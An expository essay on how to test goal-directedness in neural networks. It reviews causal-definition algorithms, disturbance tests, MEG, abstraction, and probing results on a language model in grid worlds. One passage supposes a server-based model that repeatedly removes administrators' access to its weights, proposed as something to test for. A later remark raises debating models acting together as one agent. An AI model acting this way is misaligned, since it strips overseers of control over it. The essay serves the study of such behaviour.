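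The classifier's failure shows that the information was hard to read from the raw weights, not that it was missing. A linear network with any number of layers computes a single linear map, which is the product of its weight matrices. If the two tasks have different solutions, these maps should usually differ even when the raw weights look unrelated. None of the three kinds of test requires reading this information from the weights, because they all work from behaviour.

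Rajcic and Søgaard's central argument is philosophical. If ascribing a goal is justified by how well it predicts behaviour, as Dennett holds, several ascriptions can be equally justified. A score based on such predictions describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. This is a fair description of MEG, and close to how MacDermott and colleagues present it. The argument has less force against the other tests. An observer's preferred interpretation doesn't affect whether a mouse changes direction after the cheese moves, or whether a room returns to 20 °C with the window open. But the argument does count against calling that result a goal.

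Rajcic and Søgaard still see a role for measurement. They recommend placing AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watching how goal-directed behaviour develops, without first defining the goals. They suggest looking for persistence, among other features. But to recognise persistence, an observer must decide which outcome the system keeps returning to and which disturbances it has to overcome. A recovery test requires the same two choices.

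## Which tests can be run on large neural networks?

A trained network is in some ways easier to test than a mouse. An experimenter can copy it, rerun it from the same starting point, and replace its actions with recorded ones. A simulated environment is also easy to change, and Kenton and colleagues mention that their algorithms could run automatically in software simulations. But the tests differ greatly in how many experiments they need.

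### Counting the experiments

Algorithm 1 can require many settings because it fixes every other variable while it examines one. If there are *n* variables with *k* possible values each, the other *n* − 1 variables have *k*^(*n* − 1) combinations of values. Two settings can be enough to find an arrow, but the experimenter has to try every combination to rule one out. Examining all *n* variables can therefore take up to *n* × *k*^(*n* − 1) settings.

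Each ordinary variable also has a mechanism, which doubles the number of variables. These are the counts if every variable, including the mechanisms, has only two values:

| Ordinary variables | Variables including mechanisms | Settings, at most | Training runs for one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 192 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 5,120 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 10,485,760 | 512 |

The last column applies to a fixed-weight policy, which can respond to a new mechanism only through retraining. The experimenter has to train it once for each combination of the other mechanisms and examine the resulting policy. 512 training runs are feasible for a small network in a grid world, but not for a large language model. The remaining settings can be tested on a policy that is already trained.

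Two values are also too few for most mechanisms. A binary variable can depend on two binary causes in 16 deterministic ways, and on three in 256. The correctness theorem assumes that the experimenter can impose any of these.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the procedure may not be the most efficient. Ordinary variables never form loops, so a standard method for loop-free graphs could find the arrows among them, and a method that allows loops could handle the mechanisms. Faster methods usually rely on stronger assumptions, and an experimenter would have to check that these hold for feedback loops, since Kennaway's simulations violate faithfulness, one of the most common assumptions.

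Testing for one suspected goal takes much less computation than recovering the whole graph. To check whether a training process makes a policy pursue a particular reward, researchers could train the policy under two versions of the reward, then repeat both runs with the policy's actions disconnected from their effects. If the policies differ in the first pair of runs but not in the second, the reward is probably a goal of the training process. Because training is partly random, each of the four runs would need several repetitions.

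### Disturbing a network

The disturbance test needs no retraining, and the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of candidate variables. In a simulation, the experimenter can measure what would happen without control instead of predicting it from physics. They can run the network once and record its actions, apply a disturbance and let the network respond, then apply the same disturbance while replaying the recorded actions. With 20 candidates and five disturbances for each, this takes 201 runs, or a few times as many if the network's output is random.

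The test for the controlled variable requires a closed loop. A network that labels X-ray images has no loop, because its labels don't affect the next image. A language model that answers a single question doesn't have one either, but a language model that runs commands on a server and reads the results does.

Rajcic and Søgaard mention a language model that might try to stop people from getting administrator access to its weights. To test this, an experimenter could restore the administrators' access and see whether the model removes it again. The experimenter could also replay the model's earlier commands to see whether access would have lasted if the model hadn't responded. If the model removes access repeatedly, and by different routes when the first one is blocked, then lack of access is probably a controlled variable.

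The same set-up could be used for a test modelled on the causal definition. The experimenter could change the server so that the command for removing access grants it instead. A model that repeats the command behaves like the thermostat with the rewired heater, while one that uses the result to find another command has adapted within its context. In either test, the experimenter could still mistake a means for an end. The model might remove access only because it was instructed to keep the server secure, so the experimenter should repeat the test without that instruction.

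### Why MEG is expensive

To calculate MEG, an observer has to find the model policies that a utility function predicts. MacDermott and colleagues use a method called soft value iteration, which starts at the last move and works backwards. It gives each action a value that combines its immediate utility with the value of the situation it leads to. An ordinary planner would value a situation by its best action alone. The soft method instead uses

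(1/*β*) × ln(sum of e^(*β* × value) over all available actions),

which takes account of the worse actions too, since the model policy sometimes chooses them.

Suppose a mouse makes two moves and gets cheese, worth 1, only if it goes right both times. If *β* is 2, the situation after one move to the right is worth ½ ln(e² + 1), or 1.06, and after one move to the left it is worth ½ ln 2, or 0.35. Under the model, the mouse therefore goes right on the first move with probability 0.81. If it does, it goes right again with probability 0.88, so it gets the cheese 71 per cent of the time. If a real mouse succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the algorithm raises *β* and repeats the calculation until the model's success rate matches the real mouse's, which happens when *β* is ln 27, or about 3.3.

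Each repetition must cover every state. CliffWorld has 40 squares, but the state of a language model includes all the text it has received. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^47 possible texts of ten tokens. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable in high-dimensional settings. One could estimate the values from samples instead, but when the utility function is unknown, this gives only an approximate lower bound on the score.

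MacDermott and colleagues point out that scoring a language model against its own text would not be very informative, because any deterministic policy can get the maximum score against its own actions. For the model on the server, files or access rights would be better targets.

### Replacing many variables with a few

Coarse-graining means describing a system with fewer variables, each of which may stand for a group of the original ones. This reduces the work needed for every test, but the smaller model might predict the wrong responses. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a condition under which the smaller model is reliable.

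The modeller decides which detailed variables each variable in the small model stands for, how to translate their values, and how to translate changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the small model's mechanisms. The experimenter can then change the detailed system and translate the result, or translate the change and apply it to the small model. The small model is a valid abstraction if both methods always give the same probabilities. It is a strong abstraction if it is valid and every possible change to its mechanisms corresponds to some change in the detailed system.

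Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to the actor and the critic. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that the pair could appear as a single agent in a coarser graph, but did not justify using that graph. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarser model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one for a system with one step, two actions and two states. The detailed model has six ordinary variables, and the coarser one keeps only the action, the state and the reward. If all variables and mechanisms were binary, using the coarser model would reduce the maximum number of settings for Algorithm 1 from 24,576 to 192.

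The proof works because the critic's estimates match the true average rewards. An actor that follows these estimates chooses the same lever as an agent that maximises reward directly, whichever way the experimenter wires the levers. But the small model has no variable for the critic, so it can't predict what the actor does if someone freezes the critic's estimates before swapping the wiring.

Several agents can share a goal without acting as a single agent. Suppose two copies of a network each choose 0 or 1. Both get 2 points if they both choose 1, 1 point if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If each makes the best response to the other's choice, they can get stuck choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent that made both choices would always take the 2 points, so it is not a valid abstraction of the pair. It becomes a valid abstraction if each copy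 plays its part in the best joint outcome and expects the other to do the same. Algorithm 2 would treat the copies as one agent whether or not they coordinate this way, because they share a utility.

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens of each country vote on how much it pollutes. Each citizen weighs the benefit of their own country's pollution against its costs and the harm done by the world total. The small model replaces the citizens with five agents, one for each country, whose preferences have the same mathematical form as a citizen's. A neural network learned from 1,000 random changes to the citizens' preferences how to translate such changes into changes to the countries' preferences. The researchers then tried the small model on 500 new changes. These are its average errors, summed over the five countries:

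| Voting rule | Error of the five-agent model | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first row mainly checks that the fitting works, because its rule maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities, and that sum has exactly the form that the model assumes for a country's utility. The median vote is a better test because its rule doesn't guarantee that a country will behave like an agent with a utility of that form, yet the small model still removes 89 per cent of the error. Under the last rule, the result depends on which citizen is chosen, and neither prediction can account for that.

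Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if no mechanism in a group responds to any other mechanism, the group counts as an agent in a strong abstraction only in the trivial sense in which anything maximises a constant utility. The result requires the small model to keep different inputs distinct. Grouping the neurons of a frozen network into larger units therefore doesn't turn it into an agent under this definition. A network that learns within its context can still look like an agent from move to move, because a description of a single move leaves out the record of earlier moves.

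Jørgensen and colleagues propose, as future work, testing whether language models that debate each other act as a single agent. The debate is meant to let a human judge their claims, and it depends on the debaters staying opponents. The test would still require changing the real system many times to confirm that the small model predicts its responses, although a sample of the possible changes might be enough.

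### What researchers have run on trained networks

Studies of goal-directedness in trained networks have borrowed parts of these tests. In 2024, Xu and Rivera looked for goal-directedness in activations, the numbers that a network's layers compute as it runs. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on the activations of networks with sparse and dense training objectives, and took sparsity to indicate goal-directedness. Unlike the three kinds of test, this method doesn't disturb the network or its surroundings. A successful classifier would show that the two kinds of training leave different traces, but showing that one of the traces is a goal would take a separate argument.

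Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, distinguish a model's capabilities from its use of them. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method, the researchers estimate a model's capabilities in controlled environments, calculate the best behaviour possible with those capabilities, and compare it with the model's actual behaviour.

Suppose a mouse has a poor sense of smell and can tell where the cheese is only 80 per cent of the time, even in a test that requires nothing else. If it then finds the cheese in 80 per cent of ordinary rounds, it is using its full ability. MEG would give it only 0.19 out of a possible 0.69, because the measure doesn't separate a lack of ability from a lack of effort. Everitt's method also compares behaviour with a rational model, but it measures the tested model's competence separately instead of choosing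 whichever *β* fits best.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Everitt's team found that goal-directedness differs measurably from performance and generalises across tasks. Arghal and Chen's team studied OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids towards a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text, with one token per square, and chose one move at a time. The researchers used five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten random grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid. They stopped a run when it reached one and a half times the length of the shortest path.

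The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. In an analysis of single moves, 97.3 per cent were optimal on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7 per cent on 15 by 15 grids. The figure was 100 per cent on open grids and 66.6 per cent in mazes. Like Everitt's method, this analysis compares behaviour with the best way to reach a known goal, but it doesn't take the model's abilities into account.

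Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start with the goal, which kept the task equally difficult. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures. The experiment resembles a test of plasticity, Nagel's word for reaching the same goal from different starting points. The result rules out some fixed habits, since a model that always moved towards the top right corner would fail when the goal was elsewhere.

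The experiment doesn't apply the causal definition, because a move to the left still goes left in every version, and the model can see the changed grid before it moves. An experimenter could get closer to that definition by secretly swapping the effects of "left" and "right" and giving the model a record of its earlier moves and their results. The disturbance test would also fit this task, because each move changes the position the model sees next. The experimenter could push the agent back several squares partway through a run and see whether it makes up the distance.

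### A key without a door

Another of their experiments is similar to the test that separates means from ends. In one grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to collect a key to open it. It reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, although it reached the goal in 98.9 per cent.

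Removing the door cuts the link between the key and the goal, just as the coin toss cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese. A system that valued the key only as a means to the goal should then ignore it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the instructions compete with what the model learned in training, where keys are often associated with progress in games. Their prompt explained what keys and doors do, so the model had enough information to infer that the key was useless.

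They also report that 75 per cent of the mistaken moves in this grid went towards the key. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a random move will often bring the agent closer to the key.

A third grid had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the key had no effect and the paths were otherwise equally attractive. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in a matching grid without the key. With about 100 pairs of runs, the standard error of this difference would be about 6 percentage points if the runs were independent. The key seems to have affected the model's route, but the evidence that it reduced success is weak.

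### Decoding a map from the network

When the agent makes a wrong move, it may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be wrong about where the goal is. To find out which, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations. For each square, a probe used the activations and the square's coordinates to predict whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The researchers call the combined predictions for all the squares a cognitive map.

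On 11 by 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units identified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The maps were blurred, with several squares near the true goal marked as the goal. Even on the largest grids, the best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was on average less than two squares off.

The researchers then checked the model's moves against its own decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They conclude that many of the failures come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some of the matches must be coincidences. In an open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move can easily be right on the decoded map if that map shifts the goal slightly. The figure was lowest, at 37.4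 per cent, in mazes, where usually only one move is right.

The model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map at every grid size. If the model acted on its map and the probe read that map correctly, we would expect the moves to fit the decoded map better. Arghal and colleagues attribute the result to choosing a single square for the agent and one for the goal, which discards the decoded map's uncertainty about their positions. When they allowed several candidate squares, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than the real grid. But if a move counts as right whenever it suits any of the candidates, adding candidates can raise the score but never lower it.

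They also tried to decode the model's next ten moves. After the model reasoned about its move in text, the best probe predicted the first move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent before the reasoning. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning worked better. Using those, the probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

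Random guessing is a weak comparison, because paths often continue in the same direction. If an agent repeated its last direction 60 per cent of the time, guessing the same direction for all five moves would be right about 3 per cent of the time. The probe still does better than that, but by a much smaller factor than it does against random guessing.

All these results come from reading the network's activations, and the network may not use the information that a probe can read. Arghal and colleagues therefore tried activation patching, in which they copied in activations from runs where the agent or the goal was on a different square. Patching a single layer at the tokens where the probes had found the map didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when patching covered all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing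 every layer at the grid tokens is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so this doesn't reveal where the model stores the map it uses.

### What a passed test implies about the inside

A high MEG score implies very little about a network's internals, since the mouse that always goes right gets the maximum. But a system that passes the disturbance test must sense the controlled variable or something closely related to it, and must have a path from that signal to its output. To meet the causal definition, a system must also store some information about what its actions have achieved, in its parameters or in its context. Two mathematical results suggest that very successful systems must contain more than this.

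The older one is the internal model principle, which the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the 1970s for linear systems, where effects are proportional to their causes and add up. Under this principle, a controller that removes an error completely, and keeps doing so when the properties of the controlled system change slightly, must use feedback from the controlled variable. It must also contain a part that can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance without any error to drive it.

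The smoothed thermostat from the worked example has such a part. Its output stays constant when the error is zero, so it can keep supplying extra heat for as long as the window is open. Suppose the evening air cools the room by another 0.1 degrees every minute. The output must then keep rising, but it rises only while there is an error. With *b* and *κ* both at 1, the room therefore stays 0.1 degrees too cold. An engineer can remove this error by adding a second stage that accumulates the error over time and uses the total to drive the first. A controller can cancel a disturbance that swings every ten minutes only if it has a part that can oscillate with the same period.

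The controller therefore has to contain a model of how the disturbance changes over time, but not a model of windows or weather. A system that only has to keep the error small, such as a loop with a gain of 30, needs neither model.

Richens and Everitt's theorem requires a much richer model and much more from the agent, which must do well after any local change to any variable in its surroundings, including variables it can't observe. A local change changes a variable's value by a rule that ignores the other variables, for example by fixing the value, reversing it or adding a constant. The agent must also cope with changes that happen only some of the time. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment, and who has to make good decisions without experimenting on them.

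The theorem also requires the best policy to depend on the surroundings. The rare exceptions to the theorem are finely tuned tasks, such as one in which a variable affects how widely the utility varies but not its average. Like the mouse on ice, the language model in the grid isn't covered by the proof, because each move changes its position. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, but their paper doesn't prove it.

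The result is weaker for imperfect agents. The experimenter could recover the probability of 0.9 exactly from the point at which the mouse without ice changed sides, but only because that mouse was optimal. If the mouse's success rate can be up to 0.05 below the best possible, it may change sides slightly too early or too late, and the experimenter's estimate can be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.95. If the shortfall can be up to 0.1, the estimate can be anywhere from 0.82 to 1. For larger models, Richens and Everitt show that weak causal links can be missing from the reconstruction.

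The theorem doesn't specify how the agent represents the causal model. An enormous table listing the best action for every observation and every change would satisfy it. Richens and Everitt also point out that the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that some optimal regulator acts as a deterministic function of the system's state, although people often cite it as proof that every good controller must contain a model.

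Neither result locates a goal inside the network. The internal model principle takes the reference level as given, and a thermostat needs the same accumulating part whether its dial is at 17 °C or 22 °C. Richens and Everitt assume that the observer knows the utility function. They also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility function over the same variables. A mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that avoids it could therefore have the same causal model.

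Finding the goal from behaviour is difficult partly because different combinations of goals and beliefs can produce the same behaviour. A thermostat with a reference level of 20 °C and an accurate thermometer keeps a room at 20 °C, and so does one with a reference level of 22 °C and a thermometer that reads 2 degrees too high. No disturbance to the room will distinguish them. Arghal and colleagues cite a similar limit for AI systems, which Bellot and colleagues proved in 2025. Differences between an agent's internal model and its real environment restrict what an observer can infer about its goals.

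An engineer could distinguish the two thermostats by giving both an accurate thermometer, since one would then hold the room at 20 °C and the other at 22 °C. The equivalent experiment on a network would be to correct its internal map and see where it goes. For the language model in the grid, this would require finding a place in the network where changing the map changes the moves. Patching single layers did not reveal one.
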